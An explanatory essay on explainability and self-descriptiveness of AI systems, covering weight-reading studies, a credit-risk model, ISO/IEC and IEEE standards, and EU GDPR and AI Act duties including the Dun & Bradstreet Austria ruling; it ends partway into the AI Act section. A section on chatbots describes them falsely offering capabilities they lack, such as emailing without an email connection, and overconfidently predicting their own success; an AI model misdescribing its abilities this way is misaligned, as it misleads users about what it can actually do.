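# Self-descriptiveness and explainability requirements for AI systems

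## What can be explained about an AI system, and to whom

Explainability is the ability of an AI system, or of a tool attached to it, to give information that helps a particular audience understand the system. Self-descriptiveness, a related idea that applies to products in general, is the degree to which a product shows users what it can do and how to use it, without outside help. Both matter more as organisations increasingly act on the output of systems that their own staff cannot understand. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, cites a survey of British financial firms in which half the respondents only partly understood the AI technologies they used, because other companies had supplied the models.

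### Models, parameters and training

At the centre of an AI system is a model, a mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs. Davis, Lo and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Machine Learning Models of Consumer Credit Risk*, built several that take 23 facts about a borrower's credit history, such as the number of credit lines and the share of their limits in use, and return the probability that the borrower will default. What happens in between depends on the model's parameters, or weights. A very small credit model might compute

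score = w₁ × income + w₂ × debt + b

where w₁, w₂ and b are the parameters. Nobody sets them by hand. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) compares each weight to a knob: in that paper's account, an engineer chooses the form of the function, the data and a loss (a measure of how wrong the outputs are), and a numerical optimiser then tunes every knob. The optimiser works out in which direction each weight should move to reduce the loss, moves all of them slightly, and repeats. This procedure is gradient descent, and training consists of running it until the outputs are good enough.

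Anyone can see from the two-input model above that debt raises the score if w₂ is large and positive. A neural network is harder to read because each layer works on the results of the one before, so the effect of any weight depends on many others. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion weights. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Examining the network neuron by neuron does not help much, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

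Full access to the parameters does not solve this problem. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, observe that one could print every weight of a network and every intermediate value it computes. The printout would record the process exactly, but nobody could use it except for trivial problems.

An AI system might be able to understand a neural network's weights better than a person can. In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that the language model GPT-6 Astra could read and write the weights of neural networks directly. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) tested the ability to read weights in another model, Claude Opus 5.5. Ahmed trained small image classifiers of about 125,000 parameters and gave Claude every weight as plain text, with no tools and no way to run the network. Claude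 did the arithmetic well, inferring about three training updates for a network that had received three, but it was poor at working out what the networks had learned to recognise. It mistook a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy for one that sorted animal photographs, and it named an output "frog" although a feature that favoured that output responded most to trees. Ahmed also rearranged the output labels of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of pictures of vehicles and animals. Claude still found the two groups of outputs, but every pair of classes it interpreted was wrong, apparently because it relied on the usual order.

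These were mostly single runs, and Ahmed does not claim to refute the MIT report, in which the model correctly named the game that a small network had learned to play. But even in that report, the model could not tell from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic. It also had to inspect their attention patterns, which show what parts of a text a model draws on as it runs. *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark for the same skill, finds that the skill is real but at an early stage. Reading weights may become a practical way to study models, but for now disclosing a model's parameters explains very little about it.

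### The parts of an explanation

*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares four earlier definitions and merges them. It defines an explanation as information that contributes to a group's understanding of a matter, in a context and with a goal. In its running example, a coffee machine fails to carry out several orders, and the owner later learns from an app that the machine was cleaning itself. The app is the explainer, the failed order is the explanandum (the thing to be explained), and the owner is the audience. The context includes the time, the place, and the other people and systems involved. The goal might be to keep the owner's trust or, for a maintenance worker, to find a fault.

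One of the earlier definitions required an explanation to make any representative of the group understand. Leue and colleagues deliberately chose the weaker wording "contributes to" because, they argue, explaining usually takes several exchanges. Their definition is more realistic, but it doesn't specify how much understanding is enough, which a legal duty to explain has to define.

They also distinguish the system that explains, S_E, from the system it explains, S_X. A system is self-explainable if and only if S_E = S_X. The coffee machine is not self-explainable, because the app explains it. A language model that gives reasons for its own answer seems to qualify. But even when S_E = S_X, the explanation may not come from the same operation that produced the decision, as Sheh and Monteath note of networks that learn to produce explanations.

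### Five things to explain

*Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019) mentions that people may not understand an event inside a system, a decision, the system's behaviour under certain circumstances, or how to use the system to reach some goal. For AI, it helps to distinguish five things to be explained. The credit model of Davis and colleagues can illustrate four of them.

- What the system can do. The model estimates the risk that a borrower will default on a home equity line of credit. It has no inputs about the wider economy, so it cannot estimate how a recession would change that risk.
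- How it is built. It is a neural network with 23 inputs, trained on a dataset that the credit-scoring company FICO released.
- How it behaves in general. A higher average age of credit lines lowers the predicted probability of default. The time since the last request for credit has a less simple effect: short and long gaps both lower the prediction, while middling ones raise it.
- Why it gave one output. A particular refusal might come down mainly to how much of the applicant's credit limit was in use.
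- What computation produced the output. Here a better example is a small network, discussed by Sharkey and colleagues, that learned to add numbers which wrap round, as hours do on a clock. People would add and carry. The network had learned a method based on the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves, and researchers worked this out only in retrospect.

The reason for an output is different from the computation behind it, though the two are easily confused. If the network were adding hours, someone could correctly explain that nine plus five gives two because twelve hours make a full turn, without knowing that the network used waves to calculate the answer. Someone who wants to predict the network's mistakes will need to know about the waves. Sheh and Monteath make the general point that infinitely many explanations fit any one decision, just as infinitely many curves pass through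 a single point, but only one explanation matches the process that produced the decision.

### Explainability, interpretability and transparency

Sources define explainability and interpretability differently. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find no commonly agreed definition of explainability. They use the word for the extent to which someone can explain a model's output to a human, and interpretability for the extent to which a human can understand the model's inner workings. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, nearly reverses these meanings. It uses explainability for how a system made a decision, and interpretability for why the system made it and what the output means to the user. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, treat the terms as more or less interchangeable.

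The usage of Pérez-Cruz and colleagues is more helpful because it separates what a person can learn from the model itself from what a separate tool can supply. In their usage, interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow how a model works from the model alone, while explainability also covers information from other tools. Transparency is disclosure, whether or not the recipient can understand it. NIST's "meaningful" transparency also requires the disclosure to suit the recipient's role and knowledge. It is still useful to distinguish transparency from explainability, because a company that publishes every weight of its model is transparent but may not have explained anything.

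An inherently interpretable model is simple enough that its own rule serves as the explanation. The usual example is a small decision tree, which reaches its output through a few if-then questions. The tree must be small because people can take in only about seven rules at once, according to an estimate cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues. Davis and colleagues regard a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, as in effect a black box, even though a person could read each tree.

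When nobody can read a model, a separate method can produce explanations after training, called post-hoc explanations. (Leue and colleagues use "post-hoc" differently, for any explanation that comes after the event.) Local explanations concern a single output, while global ones describe the whole model. One common method fits a simpler model to the original's behaviour and derives the explanation from the simpler model.

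Accuracy is the standard reason for not using readable models everywhere, but on the FICO data they were only modestly less accurate. The neural network of Davis and colleagues reached 74.75%, against 70% to 72% for one or two simple rules. Davis and colleagues present their models as proofs of concept, so the figures do not settle what a bank would lose in practice. But a few percentage points may be worth giving up where a decision has to withstand a challenge.

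### One refusal, four explanations

Davis and colleagues also ran their model on a customer with no credit record, for whom all 23 fields contained the code −9. The model estimated the probability of default at 0.75. A lender who followed it would refuse the loan, and several people might ask why.

The applicant wants to know the reason for the decision and what would change it. "We have no credit record for you" largely answers both questions. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2026) reports a similar view from a consultant, one of twenty finance professionals interviewed. The consultant said that a sentence about a low balance is enough for the customer at the final step, and that the explanation becomes more technical the further back one traces the decision. Telling the applicant that a similar person was also refused would be of little use. *Creation of User Friendly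 Datasets* (2019) gives this as an example of an explanation that serves the AI scientist instead.

The bank's reviewer, a loan officer who can accept or overturn the recommendation, has to judge whether it is sound in this case. Arya and colleagues suggest showing the officer similar past applicants. Here, the comparison would show that the model had learned from nobody like this applicant, because the researchers had left customers without records out of the training data. The reviewer also needs the information in a familiar form. A professional interviewed by Evite and colleagues had shown a business team charts of how much each input contributed to a credit score. The team was used to the coefficients of simpler statistical models and could not understand the charts, so the interviewee had to translate them by hand into descriptions that matched how the team already thought.

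An explanation of a single refusal is less useful to a regulator, who needs to know whether the system as a whole complies with the law. That includes whether the model refuses everyone with an empty file and whether this affects some groups more than others. Davis and colleagues chose the case as a stress test for this audience.

The engineer wants to know where the 0.75 came from. An encoding step sorted the −9s into bins along with ordinary values before they reached the network, so the prediction may depend as much on the encoding as on anything about the borrower. An engineer would also want to know about the gap in the training data. Sheh and Monteath think researchers have largely forgotten explanations of this kind. Most methods describe how a model used its inputs, but not how training made it work that way.

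All these accounts can be true at once, but the parties may want different ones given. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) present explanations of a credit decision to legal experts and discuss how the bank's and the customer's interests can diverge. In the example of the empty file, an applicant who learned that the model had never seen a comparable case would have good grounds to contest the refusal, so the bank might prefer to say only "no credit record".

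### Understandable, and true

An explanation of an AI system can be judged by whether its audience can understand it and whether it is true of the system, and it can meet either standard without the other. A printout of all the weights, for example, is accurate but unintelligible. It is harder to notice when an explanation is clear but inaccurate. Some of the professionals in the study by Evite and colleagues use language models to turn numerical explanations into readable prose, and one warned that the result may bear little relation to the actual input. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean how closely an explanation matches what the model did, and "plausibility" to mean how convincing it is to the person who receives it. Even a careful method can be somewhat unfaithful. For the customer with the empty file, the simplified stand-in that Davis and colleagues used to explain their network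 predicted 0.68, while the network gave 0.75.

Whether an explanation must describe the system's real process depends on its purpose. Sheh and Monteath think that when a user asks a service robot about a surprising detour, an answer the user will accept may be better than the true one, provided it fits the robot's behaviour. For accident investigation or legal compliance, they require the real process. They add that a user may be unable to tell which kind of answer they have received.

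Leue and colleagues go further by counting only "provably correct" information as an explanation in their final definition. This is feasible for a coffee machine, whose designers worked from a model of how it operates. Nobody has such a model of a large neural network, so the definition, taken literally, would rule out almost every explanation of one. It seems better to accept, as we do in ordinary speech, that an explanation can be false, and then to test it.

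## Self-descriptiveness as a quality of software and of AI systems

In the 1970s, self-descriptiveness was a property of program code that mattered to programmers. *Quantitative Evaluation of Software Quality* (Boehm, Brown and Lipow, 1976) defined it as the extent to which code contains enough information for a reader to work out or check its objectives, assumptions, constraints, inputs, outputs, components and revision status. Programmers could supply this information in comments, which are notes in a program that the computer ignores. They could also leave earlier versions of the code in place but disabled, so readers could see what had changed.

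Boehm and colleagues arranged the qualities of good code in a tree. Maintainable code has to be understandable and testable, and both require self-descriptiveness. Ease of use was on another branch, where the nearest equivalent to self-descriptiveness was "communicativeness", which meant that a program's inputs were easy to specify and its outputs easy to take in. In this scheme, people who only ran the program did not need it to be self-descriptive.

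McCall's quality model, drawn up for the US Air Force in 1977, similarly defined self-descriptiveness as the attributes of software that explain how it implements a function. The model linked it to five qualities that matter to people who test, change, move or reuse software, and did not list it under usability.

Self-descriptiveness was hard to measure even in code. Boehm and colleagues tried counting a program's comments and averaging their length, but they could easily recall programs with a few short comments that were much clearer than programs with many long, badly written ones. One of their tools instead checked that each module began with a standard comment and that comments explained any jump to another part of the program. The tool could detect missing comments but couldn't check whether the existing ones were true.

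The code that runs a neural network can be short and well commented, but the network's behavior depends mostly on its weights, which have no comments explaining them. An AI system could therefore score well on the 1976 definition even if its own engineers understood little about how it worked.

### From the programmer to the user

The international standard ISO 9241-110, *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2006), applies the term "self-descriptiveness" to the dialogue between a user and a system. A dialogue is self-descriptive to the extent that users can tell at any time which dialogue they are in, where they are within it, what they can do next and how to do it. The standard's principles derive from an earlier German standard, according to Userfocus' *ISO 9241 Part 110*.

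The standard gives everyday examples. An office phone has clearly labelled buttons for recording a message or forwarding calls, and it shows whether forwarding is on. An online shop displays all the steps of a purchase and marks the current one. A field for a credit card's expiry date shows the format to use. The standard also recommends that users seldom need to consult a manual.

In both definitions the product itself provides the information, but who reads it and what it covers have changed. The programmer in 1976 needed to know what the code was for and what it assumed, whereas the phone's owner needs to know only which button to press.

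The second edition, ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2020), renamed the dialogue principles "interaction principles" and kept self-descriptiveness among them. Its recommendations on self-descriptiveness fall under two headings: whether information is present and obvious, and whether the system clearly indicates its processing status. ISO confirmed this edition in 2025, but its scope excludes the specifics of AI features.

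ISO/IEC 25010, the general model of product quality, did not include self-descriptiveness until its second edition in 2023. According to ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2026), the draft companion standard 25023, that edition renamed "usability" to "interaction capability" and added self-descriptiveness to its components, which already included learnability and operability.

*Interaction Capability* gives the new definition as the degree to which a product presents appropriate information, where the user needs it, to make its "capabilities and use immediately obvious" without excessive interaction with the product or the need to consult documentation, a help desk or other users. The 2006 definition concerned a user's position in a dialogue and the actions open to them, while the 2023 definition concerns the whole product and includes what it can do, which matters a great deal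 for AI. A phone's functions are more or less visible on its buttons, but a text box doesn't show what the language model behind it can or cannot do.

None of the user-centred definitions requires a product to give reasons for its output, and all of them concern only the user. When a loan officer uses a credit model to assess an applicant, the officer is the user, and the applicant may never see the screen. The product can therefore be fully self-descriptive under these definitions without giving the applicant any information.

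### A measure of self-descriptiveness

The 2026 draft of 25023 does offer a measure, although only one. It is a ratio:

X = A / B

where B is the number of tasks that users perform with the product, and A is the number of those tasks for which the product provides understandable information about how to perform them. A banking app that supports 20 tasks and gives clear instructions for 17 would score 0.85. The draft sets no pass mark, because the right level depends on the product and its users. It also notes that what counts as understandable varies with a user's background knowledge, which evaluators can take into account.

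This measure is better than counting comments because someone has to judge whether the information makes sense. But the formula has no separate term for correctness. The closest check is under operability, where ISO/IEC measures the share of a product's messages that convey "the right outcome or instructions to the user". An evaluator who tested only self-descriptiveness could give a high score to clear but wrong instructions.

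Another difficulty is that B has no natural value for a general-purpose chatbot. A banking app has a countable list of tasks, but people ask a chatbot to do almost anything. An evaluator would have to choose a sample of tasks, and the score would depend on the choice. A sample of common requests would probably miss the unusual ones, where users are most likely to be unsure what the system can do.

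### What the AI standards add

ISO/IEC 25059 adapts the general quality model to AI. According to arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, a summary for software architects, it adds six components to the model, two of which, transparency and user controllability, come under interaction capability. It also changes the definition of functional correctness because AI systems do not usually give correct results in all circumstances. Self-descriptiveness therefore requires more of an AI system than naming its task. "Converts pounds to euros" fully describes what a currency converter can do, but the user of an image classifier that "identifies skin cancer" also needs to know how often it is wrong, and on which images.

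The first edition of ISO/IEC 25059 was published in 2023 and is being revised. ISO/IEC's *Software engineering*, the official page for the revision, mentions explainability among the things that the model accounts for and ordinary quality models do not. However, arc42's list of components has no separate entry for explainability, and the closest one is transparency.

ISO/IEC TS 6254, *Information technology* (2025), a technical specification, defines explainability as the property of an AI system that enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour. It defines transparency as the property that "appropriate information about the system is communicated to relevant stakeholders". This information can include the system's performance, limitations, data sources and design choices. An earlier ISO/IEC definition required only that the information be "made available",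 so the new wording is somewhat more demanding for whoever discloses it.

The specification concedes that the field's terminology is inconsistent and uses "explainability" as an umbrella term. Much of it is a catalogue of methods, from analysing a model's errors to building models that people can read. It also lists the groups an explanation might serve, and separates the AI user from the AI subject, such as the applicant whom the loan officer assesses. This fills a gap in the older definitions, although the specification offers guidance and does not require that anyone receive an explanation. (European bodies are writing separate standards to support the EU's AI Act.)

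IEEE 7001-2021, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for each of several groups, including users, bystanders and accident investigators. For users, level 1 requires accessible information about how the system works and what it will do in typical situations, and level 2 requires interactive training. At level 3, users can ask the system why it has just done something and get a brief answer. At level 4, they can ask what it would do in a hypothetical situation. At level 5, the system explains itself continuously and adapts its explanations to what the user needs to know.

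The scale's early levels are close to self-descriptiveness and its later ones to explainability, which makes it useful to a buyer, who can specify a level and test for it. But a system that answers "why did you do that?" promptly but incorrectly appears to have the function level 3 requires, so a buyer would also need to specify a test of accuracy.

### Putting correctness into the definition

Leue and colleagues want standards to have a single, precise definition of an explainable system. Their definition describes a system S_E, in a context C_E, that can produce an explanation E of an explanandum X by some means M. The explanandum belongs to a system S_X in a context C_X, and the explanation serves a target group G and a goal θ. An engineer specifies what each symbol stands for in a given case. For a loan, S_X might be the credit model, S_E a separate explanation tool, X one refusal, G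 rejected applicants and θ their ability to contest the decision.

Two systems need two contexts because an explanation may reach someone at another time and place, as happened with the owner of the coffee machine. With this definition, one can also specify whether an explanation should arrive before, during or after the event.

Two of the four definitions that Leue and colleagues compare already leave open who or what produces the explanation, although they present the separation of the two systems as a change from all existing definitions. In 2019, *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* explicitly stated that the means of producing an explanation can be another system, the system itself or a human expert. Leue and colleagues' definition is narrower in this respect because it restricts the explainer to systems, but it adds a separate context for each system.

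Their more controversial proposal, mentioned earlier, is to make correctness part of the definition of an explanation. They argue that only correct information can ultimately serve goals such as trust. In their case study, an ambulance driver asks a traffic management system how to get through a junction that is hard to see, where a fluent but mistaken answer could cause a crash. The system sends a route, along with live images of the junction so that the driver can check the route.

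The ambulance example shows why correctness matters, but not why it belongs in the definition of an explanation. Leue and colleagues already list correctness as one of nine requirements for an explainable system, and a requirement would protect the driver just as well. If false explanations did not count as explanations, a standard would need another word for what a faulty system produces. Leue and colleagues also acknowledge that a model of the surroundings is always somewhat idealised, so even a well-designed traffic system could not prove everything it told the driver. They concede that correctness is desirable but "not necessary for explanations".

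Their proposal is more persuasive as a criticism of existing measures. They define a good explanation as one that is correct and measurably helps its audience understand. The draft measure in 25023 covers part of the second condition and omits the first. Testing the two conditions separately would catch instructions that are clear but false, which the draft measure can miss.

### A loan terminal and a manual

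Suppose a bank's self-service terminal uses the credit model described earlier to estimate the risk that a borrower will default. The screen names every field, shows the format for each entry, lists the steps and indicates when the model is calculating. Then it displays "Application refused". By the 2006 definition the terminal is highly self-descriptive, because the applicant always knows where they are and what to do next. It also does well by the 2023 definition if it makes clear what it can assess and how reliably. But it is not explainable with respect to that decision, because it gives no reason for the refusal.

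The last phrase is necessary because *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* treats explainability as relative to what is being explained (the explanandum) and to an audience. The terminal does explain how to apply for a loan, but a supplier who called it "explainable" without saying what it explains would be telling a half-truth. A buyer should ask the supplier to name the explanandum.

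Now suppose that the bank replaces the terminal with a program that has a bare command line and an excellent 200-page manual. The manual covers the model's inputs, its training data, its error rates and the rule that turns a probability into a refusal. The program itself cannot answer questions. The definitions disagree about this case:

- By the 2023 definition the program has poor self-descriptiveness, because users have to rely on documentation. ISO/IEC also notes that a manual contributes to a product's quality but is not a product in its own right.
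- By the 1976 definition it might have excellent self-descriptiveness, if the programmers put the same information into the code as comments.
- In *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems*, manuals count as explanations, and the program is explainable to anyone who can follow the manual. The paper regards them as the typical way to explain what a system can and cannot do.
- For Leue and colleagues, the manual is not a system that can produce explanations, so it does not make the program explainable.

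The 2019 view seems the most sensible. A good manual helps people understand a system, and it would be odd for a definition of explainability to ignore that. But the bank's manual was written before any applications arrived. It can describe the general rule, which may be enough for a simple model, but if the model is a neural network, somebody or something else has to explain why it refused a particular person.

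### Chatbots that misdescribe themselves

Users can ask a chatbot what it can do, but what it tells them may be false. For example, a chatbot might offer to email a document although nobody has connected it to an email account. The offer is clear, appears where the user needs it and requires no manual, but because it is false, it makes the chatbot's capabilities less obvious than if it had made no offer. By any reasonable reading of the 2023 definition, this makes the chatbot less self-descriptive.

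Such mistakes occur because a language model is trained mostly on text written before it existed, some of which describes other chatbots. Its abilities also depend on which tools the deploying company connects to it, and the model has no information about these tools unless someone provides it. Researchers have also tested whether a model can predict its own performance on a task, which is a separate question.

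Yin and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023), tested whether 20 language models could recognise unanswerable questions, such as those on which there is no scientific consensus. The test mixed 1,032 unanswerable questions with 2,337 answerable ones. GPT-4 scored 75.5% on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, compared with 84.9% for people. However, the test reveals little about the limits specific to a model, because the unanswerable questions are ones that nobody can answer.

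In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate the probability that they would succeed at a programming task, then compared the estimates with the results. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would complete from those they would fail. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although successive Claude models from Anthropic did improve. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they worked.

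Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so the exact error rates are probably out of date. But greater ability does not automatically make a model's account of its abilities more accurate. If a model improves at a task and its confidence rises equally fast, it will be as overconfident as before. Evaluators therefore need to test each new model's statements about itself, and not infer their accuracy from its performance on other tests. (Whether a model can accurately explain why it gave a particular answer is a different matter again.)

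### Descriptions by the maker and by the system

Users can instead rely on the developer to describe the system. In 2019, Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that accompany a trained model and state its intended uses, how it was evaluated, and how well it performs, including for different groups of people. Developers of large language models now often publish system cards, which are usually much longer and report tests of a model's abilities, risks and safeguards.

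A card has advantages over a chatbot's description of itself. Its figures come from tests, other people can try to reproduce them, and everyone reads the same text, whereas a chatbot may give two people different answers if they word the same question differently. But the maker has a commercial interest in what the card includes. The card may also describe a model in general, while the user has a particular product, to which another company has added instructions and tools. For example, the card for the model behind the chatbot that offered to send an email might correctly state that the model can use email software, even if the chatbot has no access to any.

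Few users will read a card, and under the 2023 definition of self-descriptiveness they shouldn't have to. A card also reports averages, so a user who reads that a model completes 60% of programming tasks of some kind still doesn't know whether it will complete theirs. The model's own estimate of its chance of success could help. Barkan and colleagues found that most models' estimates distinguished easier tasks from harder ones to some extent but were too high overall. The maker's tests could supply the correct average, which could then be adjusted for the user's task using the model's estimate. For fixed facts, such as whether the product can send email, the deployer can give the chatbot an accurate list of its tools and test whether its answers match.

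A chatbot that did all this well would be self-descriptive, but it could still be unable to explain why it gave a particular answer, just as the loan terminal could not explain a refusal. Conversely, a credit model that runs on a server with no user interface is not self-descriptive, but a separate tool might explain each of its decisions to an applicant. The two qualities overlap only when the explanation concerns what a system can do and how to use it. A buyer or regulator who wants both therefore has to ask for both, and to test whether the information is true.

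## What the law requires to be explained

A bank terminal that displays only "Application refused" may be self-descriptive, but in the EU or the United States the bank would usually have to tell the applicant more. In the EU, two laws create most of these duties. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers the use of personal data, with or without AI. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. It already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). American credit law has required lenders to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026.

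The two EU laws use different names for the parties. Under the GDPR, the controller decides why and how to process personal data, and the data subject is the person the data describe. Under the AI Act, the provider makes an AI system, the deployer uses it, and the affected person is someone about whom the deployer makes a decision using the system's output. When a bank buys a credit model, the bank is both controller and deployer, the applicant is both data subject and affected person, and the model's maker is the provider.

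| Duty | Who owes it | To whom | About what | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | Controller | Data subject | The existence of automated decisions, the logic involved and the likely consequences | On collecting the data, or normally within a month if the data came from elsewhere |
| GDPR, Article 15 | Controller | Data subject who asks | The same, including how the controller reached a particular result | Normally within a month of the request |
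| AI Act, Article 11 | Provider | Authorities | The system's logic, design choices, data and tests | Before the system goes on the market; from December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider | Deployer | How to interpret the output, and the system's accuracy and limits | With the system; from December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider and deployer | Staff who oversee the system | What the system can and cannot do, and what its output means | During use; from December 2027 |
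| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer | Affected person who asks | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | On request, with no set deadline; start date unclear |
| US Regulation B | Lender | Applicant | The specific principal reasons for a refusal | Within 30 days of a completed application, or on request |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, Article 34 | Businesses that develop or offer high-impact AI | People who use the system or whom it affects | The result, the main criteria and an outline of the training data, as far as technically feasible | Since January 2026 |

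The December 2027 dates are for the uses of AI listed in Annex III of the AI Act, which include credit scoring and recruitment.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The regulation's example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. A controller that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person have a human intervene, express their point of view and contest the decision.

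Article 22 of the GDPR does not mention explanations. Recital 71, in the preamble, lists the right to "an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards, but a recital only helps courts to interpret a law and cannot create a right by itself. Articles 13 to 15 are binding and entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. Under Articles 13 and 14, the controller provides this information when it obtains the data, usually before making a decision, so the information can only be general. A person can invoke Article 15 after a refusal, but its wording is almost identical to that of Articles 13 and 14. In 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi therefore argued that the GDPR entitled people to learn how a system worked in general, but not why it had reached a decision about them.

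The word "solely" also left room for doubt. A credit agency could say that it only calculated a score and that the lender made the decision, while the lender could say that it knew nothing about the calculation. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the EU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score draws strongly on it, so in such cases the agency must provide the explanation.

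### A contract for ten euros a month

The dispute over explanations reached the Court in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer called CK in the judgment. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria that she was not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered the agency to disclose meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from having to disclose more than it already had.

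In October 2019 the Austrian Federal Administrative Court ruled against the agency. The agency had told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the court found that this did not let her understand how the agency had calculated her score.

CK now had a final judgment but still no explanation. She asked the City of Vienna, the enforcing authority, to act on the judgment. The city refused because it thought the agency had done enough, even though the agency had told her nothing new since the ruling. CK challenged the refusal before the Vienna Administrative Court, which then had to decide exactly what the agency should disclose. It appointed an expert, who asked for:

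- the personal data that went into each factor, such as CK's date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that the agency had assigned to CK for each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value, such as a range of ages that the agency treated alike.

The expert also wanted a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. She could use these to check whether the agency had used the rule it described.

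The score the agency disclosed to CK showed very good credit, but according to the profile behind the refusal, she could not afford €10 a month. The Vienna court saw clear indications that the agency's information was false. It asked the Court of Justice whether CK was entitled to enough information to verify what she had been told, because otherwise any controller could give an incorrect account and the right of access would be useless.

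### What "actually applied" requires

The Court of Justice of the EU ruled on 27 February 2025 that Article 15 gives people a genuine right to an explanation. In paragraph 58, it described this as an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using a person's data to obtain a specific result, such as a credit profile. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible.

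The Court first compared the regulation's wording in different languages. The Dutch and Portuguese versions require useful information and the Romanian version relevant information, while the English "meaningful" can suggest both intelligible and valuable. The Court treated these senses as complementary, so an explanation has to satisfy all of them. Where the English version uses "logic", the Czech and Polish versions use words for "procedure" and "principles". The Court then considered the explanation's purpose. People have a right to contest automated decisions, and they cannot exercise it properly without first understanding the reasons.

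Several more specific rulings follow:

- A complex formula is not enough by itself, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible (paragraph 59).
- The complexity of the calculation does not excuse the controller from explaining it (paragraph 61).
- The national court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result (paragraph 62).
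- If the real profile differed from the one disclosed, the agency must explain the difference, including how it obtained the real result (paragraph 65).

Paragraph 61 also requires the explanation to show the person which of their data the controller used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". The release is not binding, but even without it, a list of inputs alone would hardly describe a procedure.

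The most demanding word in the judgment is "actually", because an explanation that CK found clear and convincing would still breach Article 15 if the agency had calculated her score in some other way. The Court therefore requires explanations to be faithful, in the sense introduced earlier, as well as intelligible. Paragraph 62 is harder to reconcile with this requirement. A statement that CK would have passed if she had lived at another address may be true and useful, but it reveals little about the procedure that led to the refusal. Paragraph 62 concerns whether such a statement is transparent and intelligible enough, and it leaves that finding to the national court, so reading it as approval of every explanation of that form is risky. Later sections discuss how to find such statements and whether they satisfy the judgment.

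The Court was less helpful when the Vienna court asked whether CK must be able to check that the explanation was true. It answered that a different part of Article 15 let her check whether her personal data were correct. It did not go through the expert's list item by item or give her a right to see other people's scores for comparison. CK is thus entitled to a true explanation but may have no way of telling whether she has received one. Data protection authorities are better placed to check, because the GDPR lets them demand all the information they need from a controller.

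### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a company's trade secrets. The Court of Justice of the EU held that the GDPR does not permit such a rule, because the competing interests must be weighed in each case and the rule decides the outcome in advance. A controller that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or another person's data, must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see.

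This protects companies from having to give their formula to anyone who asks, but they can no longer avoid all scrutiny by calling it secret. Someone independent may also compare the explanation with the real procedure, which CK could not do herself. But this check happens only if there is a dispute, and disputes can be slow. CK's began before October 2019, and the 2025 ruling did not end it, because the Court of Justice interprets EU law and sends the case back to the national court.

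### A pending change to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as an attempt to cut the cost of complying with EU digital laws. The proposal would replace the right in Article 22 not to be subject to fully automated decisions with a list of cases in which such decisions are allowed. It would also clarify that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it, so a bank could automate its refusals with less legal risk.

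The member states agreed on their position on the data protection part of the package on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that negotiations with the Parliament and the Commission come next. Until they finish, the existing Article 22 applies. The Commission's rewording would make automated decisions easier to justify but keep the duty to explain them, so explanations might matter to more people.

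### What providers must explain under the AI Act

The GDPR requires controllers to explain their decisions, but a bank that bought its credit model may not know how the model works. The AI Act addresses this by also imposing duties on the providers of "high-risk" systems. The category includes the uses listed in Annex III, with some exceptions for systems that pose no significant risk.

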